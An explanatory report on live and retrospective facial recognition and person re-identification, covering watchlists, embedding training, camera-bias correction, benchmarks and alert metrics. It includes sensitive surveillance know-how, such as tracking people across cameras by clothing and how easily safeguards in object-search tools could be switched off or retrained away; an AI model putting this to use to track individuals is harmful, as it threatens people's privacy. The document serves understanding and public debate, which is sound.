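# Matching faces and bodies in crowded public places: accuracy, errors and the case for and against deployment

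## What is matched: faces, bodies and watchlists

Facial recognition in public places compares the faces of passers-by on camera with stored pictures of particular people. Police forces use it to look for wanted or missing people in streets and stations, and to identify people in recordings. Person re-identification, or re-ID, is a related technique that compares whole bodies, including clothing, to find the same person in another camera's footage. It helps investigators work out where someone came from and went next, even without knowing the person's name.

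Face matching and body matching are both in regular use. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition as of March 2026. In the United States, MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) described Track, a tool from the video analytics company Veritone. Track follows people through recorded video by body size, hair, clothing and accessories, without using the face. It had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities.

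Body matching began as a tracking problem. Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann's *Person Re-identification* (2016) traces it to 1997, when Huang and Russell used probability theory to predict how an object in one camera's view would look in another's, using features that included vehicle length and velocity. Zajdel, Zivkovic and Kröse introduced the term "person re-identification" (re-ID) in a 2005 paper on multi-camera tracking. A year later, Gheissari and colleagues matched 44 people across three cameras from appearance alone, and re-ID became a separate subject. Researchers began using neural networks for re-ID in 2014. That same year, *Finding suspects in multiple cameras for improved railway protection* reported a live demonstration of re-ID in a Polish railway station, and British police gained a national tool for searching stored faces, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal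 framework* (2025). When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition in video, it limited its galleries to 48,000 images because poor face quality undermined accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images* (2017). Public trials still went ahead in the late 2010s. The German interior ministry tried facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the trade outlet IFSEC Global reported, and South Wales Police ran street pilots. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that two of those pilots had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law, according to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

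### From a picture to a list of numbers

A woman in a green coat walks into a station, crosses the concourse and goes down to a platform, passing several cameras. The software first has to find her in the picture. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a research system that illustrates all the steps because it handles face and body together. Its designers built it for harder conditions than a station, with cameras up to a kilometre away and drones up to 400 metres up. Its detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects of a chosen kind, puts one box around a person's body and one around the face. FarSight pairs the two by checking how much of the face box lies inside the body box. The detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so Liu and colleagues added a second detector, and the system keeps a body only if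 both find it.

In the next video frame, she is a fraction of a step further on. A tracker links her boxes from frame to frame into one sequence, called a track, so later steps can treat her walk past the camera as a single appearance. FarSight's tracker links high-confidence boxes first, then tries the doubtful ones. It can still make mistakes when people cross. If a man walks in front of her, the tracker may continue her track on him, or end it and start a new one when she reappears. FarSight reduces both errors by storing small patches of each person's appearance and checking new tracks against them.

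Crops from the track then go to separate neural networks, called encoders, for face, gait and body shape. Each encoder is trained to turn images of the same person into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. British police call a face embedding a biometric template. Templates from different products are not interchangeable, and a force that changes its algorithm has to compute new ones from the original photographs, as the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) explains. Templates in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) were small, ranging from under 100 bytes to a little over four kilobytes per face.

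Many faces never reach the matching stage. A camera captures faces sharply enough only within what police call the zone of recognition, which is generally smaller than its field of view. Someone at the edge of the picture may yield a good image of the body without a usable face.

Finally, the software compares her embedding, called the probe, with each embedding in a stored set, called the gallery, and computes a similarity score for each pair. In a live police system, a score at or above a chosen threshold raises an alert, and an officer decides how to respond. Nothing in the process up to this point has identified her by name, and whether the system can do so depends on what the gallery holds.

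### Four tasks

The same embedding can serve four quite different purposes, and people often confuse them.

| Task | Question | What the operator stores | Who gets a name | Can the answer be "nobody"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is this the person claimed? | A reference image of that one person | The person has already given one | Yes: the claim fails |
| Watchlist identification | Is this anyone on the list? | Images of the people sought | Only people on the list | Yes, and it usually is |
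| Retrospective search | Whose face is this, from a recording? | A large database of known faces | Any candidate whom a reviewer accepts | Yes, but the software may list candidates anyway |
| Re-ID | Have the cameras recorded this person before? | Video or embeddings of everyone who passed | Nobody | Yes in practice; most benchmarks rule it out |

Passport gates use verification, which ROC's *Face recognition dictionary* (2018), a glossary from a software developer, defines as comparing two face templates and applying a threshold to their similarity. The traveller cooperates and the software makes one comparison. How well software does this is a poor guide to how well it compares thousands of strangers with thousands of photographs.

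Watchlist identification on a live camera feed is called live facial recognition (LFR). Officers select the watchlist for each operation, normally as a small part of a much larger police image collection. It may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and people who pose a risk to themselves or others. NIST notes that the correct result of such a search is usually an empty list, because most of the people whose faces are checked are not on the watchlist. Operators therefore set a high match threshold, and a person reviews only the alerts. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, calls for automatic and near-instant deletion of templates that match nothing, so the woman in the green coat should leave no biometric trace if she is on no list. False alerts may stay on the system for up to 31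 days. Forces destroy the watchlist after each operation, according to *Police use of facial recognition*.

Retrospective facial recognition is used after a crime, when an investigator has a picture of an unknown face from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software searches for that face among people whom the police have photographed before. In Britain these photographs are held in the Police National Database, which has over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator examines. In NIST's scheme, the threshold for this kind of search is zero and the requester decides how many candidates to see, so the list is equally long whether or not the culprit is in the database. If he is not, every face on it belongs to someone else. An operator can shorten the list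 by setting a threshold above zero, but this sometimes removes the right person.

Live and retrospective use differ partly in timing and partly in who chooses the face. A live system processes every face it can detect, whereas in a retrospective search somebody has picked one image and has a reason for searching it. British police also use an intermediate form, operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs a person with a phone app and checks the picture against custody images on the spot. This is about as fast as a live match, but the College of Policing treats it as fundamentally different from live facial recognition because a human decided to submit that particular face. It is not verification either, because the person has often given no name to verify.

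*Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes re-ID as determining whether a particular person has appeared "in another place at a distinct time". The query can be an image, a stretch of video or a written description. In Veritone's Track, the user specifies details such as hair, shoes or a bag, and the tool assembles a timeline across video feeds. The result links sightings without naming the person, for example by matching someone at the entrance at 8.02 to someone on the platform at 8.09.

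To make that statement, the operator must have kept either the footage or the embeddings of everyone who passed, because a re-ID system has no list and any passer-by may turn out to be the subject of a later query. Re-ID names no one, but it requires the operator to keep more data than a watchlist system, which can discard the woman's template within a moment because it only checks whether she is on the list.

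Following a person from camera to camera means joining tracks, using timing and camera views as well as appearance. *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) describes a method that averages the embeddings over each track, then merges the most similar tracks first and stops when the remaining ones are too different. Tracks must also be less than a minute apart, and nobody can be on two cameras at once unless the cameras' views overlap. The one-minute limit came from that project's own data, and a large station would need a different one.

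### Open and closed sets

Suppose the woman left by a side door with no camera, and an investigator searches the platform footage for her. The simplest re-ID rule, as Zheng and colleagues set it out, compares the probe q with gallery images g₁ to gₙ of n different people and picks the person k with the highest score:

k = arg max sim(q, gᵢ), for i = 1 … n

This rule always returns somebody, in this case whoever on the platform looked most like her, perhaps another woman in a green coat. It makes sense only in a closed set, where the person is certain to be in the gallery. In an open set she may be absent, so the software must report k only if sim(q, gₖ) reaches the threshold, and otherwise report nobody.

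*Open-set Person Re-identification* (2014) splits the task in two, first deciding whether the person is in the gallery and then deciding which entry is theirs. Its tests, on 200 people and six surveillance cameras, left the problem "still largely unresolved". Real camera networks are nearly always open sets because nobody knows beforehand whether a person who passed one camera will pass another, as *Person Re-Identification by Unsupervised Video Matching* (2016) points out. Yet Ye and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing closed-world studies assumed the person was in the gallery, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) makes the same criticism of academic face research. That paper also proposes looking beyond the single best score when the gallery holds several photographs of the top-ranked person. The pattern of ranks among that person's other photographs indicates whether the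 person in the probe is in the gallery or merely resembles someone who is.

### How long a match stays good

Faces change slowly, but ageing can still cause a search to miss a match. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. The best algorithm of 2018 failed to rank the right person first in 0.3 to 0.6% of searches, and the gap in years made little difference. Ageing mattered more when a match had to reach a high score. At a threshold where only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match, the same algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.7% within two years to 2.7% after 14 to 18 years, and another leading algorithm's rose from 2.7% to 25.9%. These were mostly cooperative police portraits, and software has improved since. In slides by Grother of NIST,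 algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2014 fail on the same pair. Old photographs remain a concern in the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, which mentions faces that have aged or changed since the picture was taken.

Police can also attach a name to a face because they already hold millions of named photographs taken on arrest. No such register exists for clothing, and it would quickly go out of date because people change their clothes. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) puts the limit of the same-clothes assumption at about a day. In *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) accordingly separate short-term re-ID, for instance within a train station, where clothing is a legitimate clue, from long-term re-ID, which has to rely on face,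 body and gait. They add that algorithms that do well at the short-term task often fail at the long-term one.

A day is only a rough limit, however. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave MIT Technology Review the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter: "Their profile is going to be the same day after day." Body shape and gait last longer than an outfit, but Liu and colleagues note that clothing affects how both appear on camera, and walking speed also alters gait.

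### One name, one route

Face and body matching have complementary strengths, and a single system can combine them in two ways. FarSight fuses them by scoring face, gait and body shape separately and weighting each score by image quality, so that a blurred face counts for less. A system can also use the face to identify someone and the body to follow them. Suppose the woman in the green coat is on a watchlist after all. A camera at the ticket barrier gets a clear view of her face, and the system matches it to a name. Because the detector has linked that face to a body, the system can attach the name to her whole track. It can then use the body embedding from that track to search every other camera in the station, including those that only recorded her from behind, and trace her route.

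The software can also work backwards, naming a route that began hours earlier as soon as one camera along it gets a usable face. The weakness is that it applies the name to every link, including wrong ones. If it confuses two people in green coats on the stairs, it records a stranger's movements from there on under the woman's name, however good the original face match was.

Veritone sells facial recognition as well as Track, although in 2025 Track ran only on recorded video. The company's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a live version within a year. British official documents treat the two kinds of matching separately. The College of Policing's guidance covers locating a person who passes a camera system, but not tracking someone across a series of them. The Home Office classes searching for clothing as "object recognition", along with recognising bags and vehicles. In its example,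 police search hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a particular colour and style of jacket to find the route of the suspect wearing it.

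## How an embedding matches a person across cameras

A re-ID network learns to compute useful embeddings from pictures that people have already sorted by identity. Market-1501, a standard collection, has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people from six cameras at Tsinghua University. MSMT17 is larger, with 126,441 pictures of 4,101 people from 15 cameras. In training, the network computes embeddings for a small batch of pictures. A formula then calculates the loss, a score for how badly the embeddings are arranged, and the software adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it. After thousands of rounds, the network should also be able to match people who were never in the collection.

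*A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for matching bodies. The method starts with a network already trained on general images and trains it further with two losses, one that sorts pictures by person and one that controls the distances between the pictures' embeddings.

### Sorting people and spacing them out

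The identity classification loss treats every person in the training set as a category. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, writes it as:

L_ID = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(w_yᵢ · f(Iᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · f(Iᵢ) / τ) ]

B is the number of pictures in the batch, Iᵢ is the i-th picture, and f(Iᵢ) is the embedding that the network f computes from it. Each of the C people in the training set has a prototype, a vector wⱼ that the software adjusts along with the network. The label yᵢ identifies the person in picture i, so w_yᵢ is that person's prototype. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a higher score the more closely they point in the same direction. The first sum runs over the B pictures and the second over the C people, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the fraction. The fraction is the right person's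 share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

A network can sort well and still match badly. Each picture only has to score higher with its own prototype than with the others, which leaves room for two pictures of one person to lie quite far apart. The triplet loss therefore works on distances directly:

L_triplet = Σ max(0, d(f(a), f(p)) − d(f(a), f(n)) + α)

Here a (the anchor) is a picture of one person, p (the positive) is another picture of the same person, and n (the negative) is a picture of someone else. The function d measures the distance between two embeddings, α is a margin the engineers choose, and the sum runs over the triplets in the batch. A triplet adds nothing to the sum once the negative is at least α farther from the anchor than the positive is.

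Suppose the network gives the woman in the green coat the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) at the station entrance and (0.6, 0.8, 0) on the platform. Another woman in green gets (0.8, 0, 0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to follow the arithmetic. All three vectors have length one, so multiplying entry by entry and adding gives the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity:

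- Entrance and platform: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Entrance and the other woman: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64

If distance is 1 minus the cosine, the right picture is at distance 0.04 and the wrong one at 0.36, so a search would rank the right picture first. But with a margin of 0.4, the loss is 0.04 − 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.08, because the gap of 0.32 is smaller than the margin.

The next training step pulls the woman's two pictures together and pushes the other woman away from the anchor. The anchor moves in the direction p − n, which is (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6). If the step moved each vector by a tenth of its gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes) and then rescaled it to length one, the anchor's similarity to the woman's other picture would become 0.98, its similarity to the other woman's picture would become 0.50, and the loss would drop to zero. The anchor's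 first number, which is just as large for the other woman, would shrink from 0.80 to 0.75. Its second number, which only the woman's own pictures share, would grow from 0.60 to 0.66. If the first number happened to track the green of the coats, coat colour would count for a little less. A real step changes the network's weights rather than the vectors directly, so all other embeddings shift too, and a step that fixes one triplet can spoil another.

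The full objective is L_ID + λ L_triplet, where λ sets the weight of the second term. The network learns nothing from most triplets, since it already places, say, a man in a red jacket far from a woman in green. Metz and colleagues therefore used batches of 40 pictures, four per person, and grouped each anchor with the least similar picture of the same person and the most similar picture of anyone else. When they trained one large model with a classification loss instead, its rank-1 accuracy (how often the top result is right) fell from about 55% to about 30% on a test where people had changed clothes.

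### Margins for faces

Face networks can train on far more people, which greatly increases the number of possible triplets. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used training collections that included one with 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people. They kept the classification loss and added a margin to it. They argued that without the margin, the loss separates the people in the training set but does not space embeddings well enough for open sets, where most faces belong to strangers.

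Their method first rescales every embedding and every prototype to length one, so that only the angle θⱼ between a picture and prototype j matters. It then makes the task harder by adding a margin m to the angle between the picture and its own prototype:

L_Arc = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ]

N is the number of pictures in the batch, and the last sum runs over everyone except the right person. The scale s has the same role as 1/τ in the earlier formula. Deng and colleagues set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

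Suppose, using the similarities from the station example, that the woman's picture has a similarity of 0.96 to her own prototype and 0.64 to the only rival. Without a margin, the scale of 64 magnifies this difference so much that the loss is about a billionth, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Adding the margin increases the angle to 45 degrees, which has a cosine of only 0.71. The loss rises to about 0.013, ten million times as much, so training keeps pulling the picture towards its prototype.

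Two rival methods apply the margin differently. SphereFace multiplies the angle, and CosFace subtracts from the cosine. The expression cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃ covers both methods and ArcFace. The choice among them made little difference in Deng and colleagues' tests. On a standard set of face pairs, ArcFace scored 99.53% and CosFace 99.51%, and on pairs photographed at different ages, they scored 95.15% and 94.56%. But a margin between pictures and prototypes did better than a margin within triplets. This is compatible with Metz and colleagues' finding for bodies, because they compared triplets with a classification loss that had no margin.

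### Using the trained network

After training, engineers keep the part of the network that computes embeddings and discard the prototypes, since the people who walk past a deployed camera are not in the training set. Deng and colleagues' networks turned a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers in 9 to 15 milliseconds. For a video, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all its frames.

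A body search ranks the gallery images by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and some systems also weigh time and place. One method in Asperti and colleagues' survey uses the time between two sightings to estimate how likely it is that one person walked from the first camera to the second, and combines this estimate with the visual similarity.

### What a body model relies on

Neither loss includes a term for clothing, build or gait. Training strengthens whatever features distinguish the people in the training pictures, and clothing distinguishes them very well if each person wears the same clothes in every picture.

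Some networks are designed to pick up details. An influential design, the Part-based Convolutional Baseline, divides the network's internal map of the picture into six horizontal stripes and trains a separate classifier to identify the person from each stripe alone, such as the one around the shoes or the waist. Later designs first outline the head, upper body, lower body and shoes. Both approaches work less well when something blocks the view of part of the body.

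*Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) tested how well a general object-search model could match people by clothing alone. On CUHK03, a collection of low-resolution campus pictures, the model scored 33.8% in mean average precision (mAP), which rewards ranking all pictures of the right person above the others. It still scored 25.6% when shown only upper-body clothing, and 18.5% when shown only bags. The researchers caution that it is often impossible to tell whether the model used body shape, hair, clothes or a combination of them in any single match.

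Models differ in how well they match people who have changed clothes, when only the face, body shape and gait are left to compare. On PRCC, a clothes-changing benchmark, SapiensID, which uses faces when they are visible, scores 72.6% mean average precision (mAP) and DIFFER scores 64.7%. On LTCC, another such benchmark, DIFFER leads with 31.6% to SapiensID's 17.8%, according to Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*.

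### How the camera gets into the embedding

Two pictures from the same camera share a background, lighting and a viewing angle, and some of this ends up in the embedding. The embedding of a woman at the entrance may therefore be closer to that of a stranger at the entrance than to her own embedding from the platform.

Song, Park and Lee (2025) measured this leak in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-Identification*. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and calculated how much a picture's cluster reveals about the camera that took it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a perfect grouping by person scores above zero if some people passed only certain cameras. It would score 6.4 on Market-1501 and 0.1 on CUHK03. The CC model, trained on MSMT17 without identity labels, scored 17.1 and 17.6 on these two collections. SOLIDER, trained with labels, scored 7.3 and 1.6. The leak was worse on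 cameras that the model had not been trained on.

The researchers then looked at how an embedding changes when the same person moves from one camera to another. In some of its numbers the change is much the same for everybody, as if the second camera had added a constant. Making pictures darker had a similar effect. A constant is easy to remove:

f̂ᵢ = (fᵢ − m_c) / σ_c

Here fᵢ is the embedding of picture i, c is the camera that took it, m_c is the average of all embeddings from that camera and σ_c is their standard deviation, calculated separately for each number in the list. The result f̂ᵢ describes how the person differs from what that camera usually records.

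This made-up example uses two entries of an embedding. The average is (0.1, 0.5) for the entrance camera and (0.1, −0.1) for the platform camera. The woman's embedding is (0.4, 0.6) at the entrance and (0.4, 0.0) on the platform, a distance of 0.6. A stranger's embedding at the entrance is (0.1, 0.7), only 0.32 from hers at the same camera. Subtracting each camera's average turns both of her embeddings into (0.3, 0.1) and the stranger's into (0.0, 0.2), so hers are now identical and the stranger's is still 0.32 away.

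Real embeddings do not line up so neatly, but all 12 models that Song and colleagues tested improved on Market-1501, where none of them had trained. These four had trained on MSMT17 (mAP in %, before → after normalisation):

| Model | MSMT17 (familiar cameras) | Market-1501 | CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 29.8 → 32.2 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 8.4 → 13.5 |
| TransReID-SSL | 49.5 → 53.0 | 53.6 → 62.3 | 27.2 → 35.7 |
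| TransReID | 67.8 → 66.7 | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 |
| SOLIDER | 77.1 → 77.0 | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 |

On familiar cameras, the two models trained with identity labels, TransReID and SOLIDER, gained nothing, probably because they had little camera bias left to remove. Where there was a gain, nearly all of it came from subtracting each camera's average. For TransReID-SSL on CUHK03, this raised mAP from 27.2% to 34.7%, and dividing by the standard deviation added one more point. Subtracting a single average for all cameras raised mAP only to 27.8%, so the gain comes from treating each camera separately.

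The method is easy to apply, since an operator always knows which camera took a picture and the network needs no retraining. Using only five pictures per camera made results worse. More than 25 helped, and beyond about 100 the benefit levelled off. The method removes only part of the leak. CC's score on Market-1501 fell from 17.1 to 11.2, still well above 6.4. Part of the remainder comes from the angle of the body. In a test with pictures labelled as front, back or side views, normalising by camera raised mAP from 68.3% to 76.2%, and normalising by camera and angle together raised it to 80.5%. The method could also remove useful information. If one camera covers a staff entrance where everyone wears the same uniform, the uniform becomes part of that camera's average and no longer helps to recognise staff elsewhere.

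Camera bias does the most harm when a network learns without identity labels. It groups its own embeddings and trains as if each group were one person. If the groups partly reflect which camera took each picture, training reinforces the error. In one of Song and colleagues' runs, about 80% of the groups initially contained pictures from only one camera. Normalising the embeddings before grouping and discarding single-camera groups raised CC's mAP on MSMT17 from 29.8% to 49.1%.

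### Starting from general vision models

Most recent re-ID networks are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into small patches and repeatedly recalculates each patch's numbers using those of all the others, so it can relate a strap on the shoulder to a bag at the hip. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a body picture of 256 by 128 pixels into 128 patches. It computes one embedding for the whole picture and five more from patches with distinctive detail, then joins all six into a list of 4,608 numbers. It reached 79.8% mAP on MSMT17, compared with 67.4% for TransReID, a 2021 transformer, and 40.4% for the 2018 six-stripe design.

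The five extra embeddings add little to that accuracy. The system builds on DINOv3, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. With ordinary re-ID training and a single embedding, DINOv3 scored 76.1%.

CLIP, another popular starting point, was trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. Its loss resembles the identity classification loss, with captions in place of prototypes. Each picture has to score higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, and each caption higher with its own picture. CLIP's embeddings therefore capture much of what people mention in captions, including garments, colours and accessories. CLIP-ReID trains CLIP further on labelled pictures of people, using the two losses described above, and scores 89.6% mAP on Market-1501 in Li and colleagues' comparison.

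How well CLIP matches people without further training is less clear. Balasubramanian measured 0.43% mAP on Market-1501 with a mid-sized version, barely better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues measured 14.7% with a version of the same size. They had removed the backgrounds from the images, which probably helped but hardly explains a more than thirtyfold difference. The lower figure may come from a problem in the test set-up.

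A little further training makes general models much better at re-ID. Metz and colleagues trained 18 of them for the task in the same way. The weights typically changed by only a few hundredths of their original spread, yet the models did far better than when the original embeddings were kept and only a new classifier was added. On difficult long-range images, keeping the original embeddings lost more than half of the accuracy. Most of the large general models reached at least 89% of their final rank-1 accuracy after 128 training steps on about 41,000 pictures, roughly 5% of the full programme. A model's earlier training also mattered more than its architecture. The large version of CLIP ended about 20 points above a network of identical design that had learned from labelled photographs of objects.

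### Searching by description

CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same space, so an investigator can search with a written description instead of a picture. The text encoder turns "woman in a green coat with a black rucksack" into an embedding, and the software ranks the gallery pictures by how similar their embeddings are to it.

CLIP learned mostly from short captions and tends to miss detail. In *ROGLE*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained it to connect phrases with parts of a picture. Their software splits a long description into sentences, uses a segmentation model to divide the picture into regions such as hair, jacket and shoes, and pairs each sentence with the region it fits best. Training then moves the embedding of each description closer to that of its picture, and the embedding of each sentence closer to that of its region. Some descriptions in the training data are paired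 with the wrong picture, so the software ignores pairs that look unreliable and gives double weight to those that look reliable.

In searches by description, the right person came first 76.9% of the time on CUHK-PEDES, the oldest benchmark for this task, and 67.0% and 65.2% of the time on two others. Searches based on witnesses' descriptions would probably be less accurate. Each benchmark description matches a specific picture in the collection, whereas a witness describes someone from memory, and the camera may have filmed that person from another side. A description can also fit several people equally well. If a witness noticed only a green coat, no amount of training would let the system tell apart two women wearing green coats.

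### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It would be far too slow to compare a query with every picture in a large gallery, but it can examine a shortlist. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues built a system that uses one this way, after SapiensID and DIFFER have each searched the gallery. If the two models' top results show the same person, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking. Otherwise, it merges their shortlists, up to 16 pictures in total, and Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with no special training in re-ID, ranks them.

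The test set, CHIRLA, covers seven months in an office with seven cameras, and its participants changed clothes between sessions. Average rank-1 accuracy rose from 51.4% for SapiensID alone to 64.4%, while combining the two models' scores by formula reached only 55.0%. The merged shortlist given to the judge contained the right person in 91% of the disputed searches. Agreement between the two models is a useful sign, but they were right only 75% of the time when they agreed.

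The gain was statistically significant, although CHIRLA has only 22 people. The person being searched for was always in the gallery, so the test does not show whether the judge can detect when a shortlist contains only strangers. The judge's choices also depended on wording and order. A sentence stating which picture was the query added 5 to 8.5 points, and when the researchers swapped the order of the two shortlists, the judge picked the same person first in only 69 to 82% of disputed searches. In one failure, it treated long hair as a sign that someone was female and moved the correct pictures from places 2 to 4 down to places 9 to 11. The judge also needs far more computation than the embeddings, which took less than 0.5% of the total. For now, it suits an investigator with one important query better than a station that processes every passer-by.

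### Why a tool for finding objects can find people

Police can also use general object-search software. Given a picture of a particular car or bag, it finds the same one in hours of video. A developer who wants to avoid building a surveillance tool might train such software without any pictures of people. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this works.

Researchers built two training sets from YouTube-VIS, a collection of videos with objects of 40 kinds outlined. One set had 92,941 pictures of 3,308 objects, of which 1,792 were people. The other had almost the same number of pictures and objects but no people. They trained four kinds of network on each set, using a loss that pulls together pictures of the same object and pushes apart pictures of different ones, with most weight on the hard cases. They then used people as the queries.

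Removing people from the training set lowered accuracy only slightly. CLIP scored 88.7% mAP with them and 86.8% without, and the three other networks lost two to four points. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect overlearning, a term from earlier work for abilities that a network acquires beyond its training goal.

The 86.8% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers removed people only from this last stage of training. CLIP had already learned from captioned web pictures, many of which show people, and it scored 68.3% before the experiment. The version they trained from scratch is a cleaner test because it had never learned from people. It reached 78.4%, so the effect occurs even without CLIP's earlier training.

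The test was also easy. YouTube-VIS follows each object through a short clip, so a person's clothes and usually the lighting stay the same. The CLIP model scored much lower on low-resolution surveillance pictures, with 33.8% on CUHK03 and 23.5% on Market-1501. The version trained from scratch scored 19.6% and 17.7%. Systems built for re-ID and trained on Market-1501 exceed 90% on that dataset, but the gap is smaller when such systems are tested on cameras they weren't trained on. TransReID, trained on MSMT17, scored 43.1% on Market-1501 and 29.9% on CUHK03 before normalisation. The comparison is rough because Nguyen and colleagues used clean outlines of each person, but it puts the object-search model within the range of purpose-built systems in unfamiliar places.

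The training loss rewards similar embeddings for two pictures of the same thing and different embeddings for pictures of different things, whatever those things are. To tell one rucksack from another of the same make, a network has to register colour, pattern, proportions and small marks, which also distinguish one clothed person from another. Li and colleagues' results show the same overlap. They trained a single design separately on people, vehicles and animals, including fish, and it did well on all of them.

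Nguyen and colleagues tried two safeguards. With index exclusion, a detector looks for people and the software leaves their embeddings out of the searchable index. Confusion loss adds a penalty during training whenever two pictures of people get similar embeddings, so that even pictures of the same person end up with dissimilar ones. This method requires training on pictures of people, which the developer wanted to avoid.

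| Safeguard | People, YouTube-VIS (mAP, %) | Objects, YouTube-VIS (mAP, %) | People, CUHK03 (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 | 33.8 |
| Index exclusion | 4.4 | 89.0 | 0.9 |
| Confusion loss | 10.6 | 82.8 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 | 0.2 |

Index exclusion is clearly the better choice, as it removes nearly all ability to find people and lowers the score on objects by less than one point. Adding confusion loss lowers that score by another seven points. On a second collection with many partly hidden objects, the two together lower it by 12 points.

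Both safeguards have gaps. Index exclusion fails when the detector mistakes a person for something else. Detectors may make that mistake more often for some demographic groups, although nobody has measured this in realistic surveillance footage. Confusion loss works less well against searches for part of a person. On CUHK03, searching with a crop from the middle of the body raised mAP from 0.6% to 6.1%, and searching for bags raised it to 4.1%. Both scores are still poor, but an object-search tool has to be able to find bags, and finding a bag usually means finding the person carrying it.

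A determined operator could probably undo either measure. Index exclusion is a filter that whoever runs the software can switch off. Confusion loss changes the network itself, but Metz and colleagues needed only 128 training steps to turn general vision models into capable re-ID systems. Nobody has tested whether a network trained with confusion loss could be retrained as quickly.

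## What the accuracy figures mean

Most published re-ID results are rank-1 accuracies or mean average precision (mAP), which measure how well a system ranks the images in a gallery. A system can do this well and still raise far too many false alerts on a street.

### Scores for ranking

Suppose an investigator searches station footage for the woman in the green coat, and the gallery holds three pictures of her. One system puts them in places 1, 3 and 6, and another puts them in places 1, 2 and 3. The top result is right in both cases, so both systems get full marks for rank-1 accuracy. Average precision separates them. Balasubramanian defines it for a single search as:

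AP = (1/K) Σ P(k)

K is the number of correct pictures in the gallery, the sum runs over the places k where they appear, and P(k) is the share of the top k results that are correct. One system scores (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72 and the other scores 1. The mAP is the mean of these scores over all searches. Zheng and colleagues explain that researchers added mAP because rank-based scores count only the first correct match, whereas a user may want every sighting.

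Neither score covers open-set searches, where the person being sought may not be in the gallery. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) leaves these searches out of its scope. *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020) argues that the choice of metric influences what researchers work on, and adds a set of queries for people who are not in the gallery.

*Open-set Person Re-identification* points out that the closed-set identification rate equals the open-set rate when the system accepts every stranger as a match. Rank-1 accuracy therefore describes a system whose threshold is so low that it matches every person to someone. On a street with 50,000 passers-by, it would raise 50,000 alerts.

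### Scores for alerts

*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) scores systems on how often they find the right person at a fixed rate of false alarms. Three fractions cover most of what a police force or a passer-by would want to know:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = correct alerts ÷ passes by people on the watchlist
- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = false alerts ÷ passes by people not on the watchlist
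- Alert precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Raising the threshold lowers both TPIR and FPIR. Neither rate depends on how many wanted people walk by, because each is measured within a single group, either wanted people or everyone else. Precision counts alerts from both groups, so it can change from one day to the next with the same software and settings.

Ranking scores and alert scores can even put systems in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues tested FarSight, their long-range system, on people filmed from far away or from above with their faces visible:

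| Part of FarSight | Right person in the top 20 | Enrolled people missed at 1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three combined | 95.5% | 44.9% |

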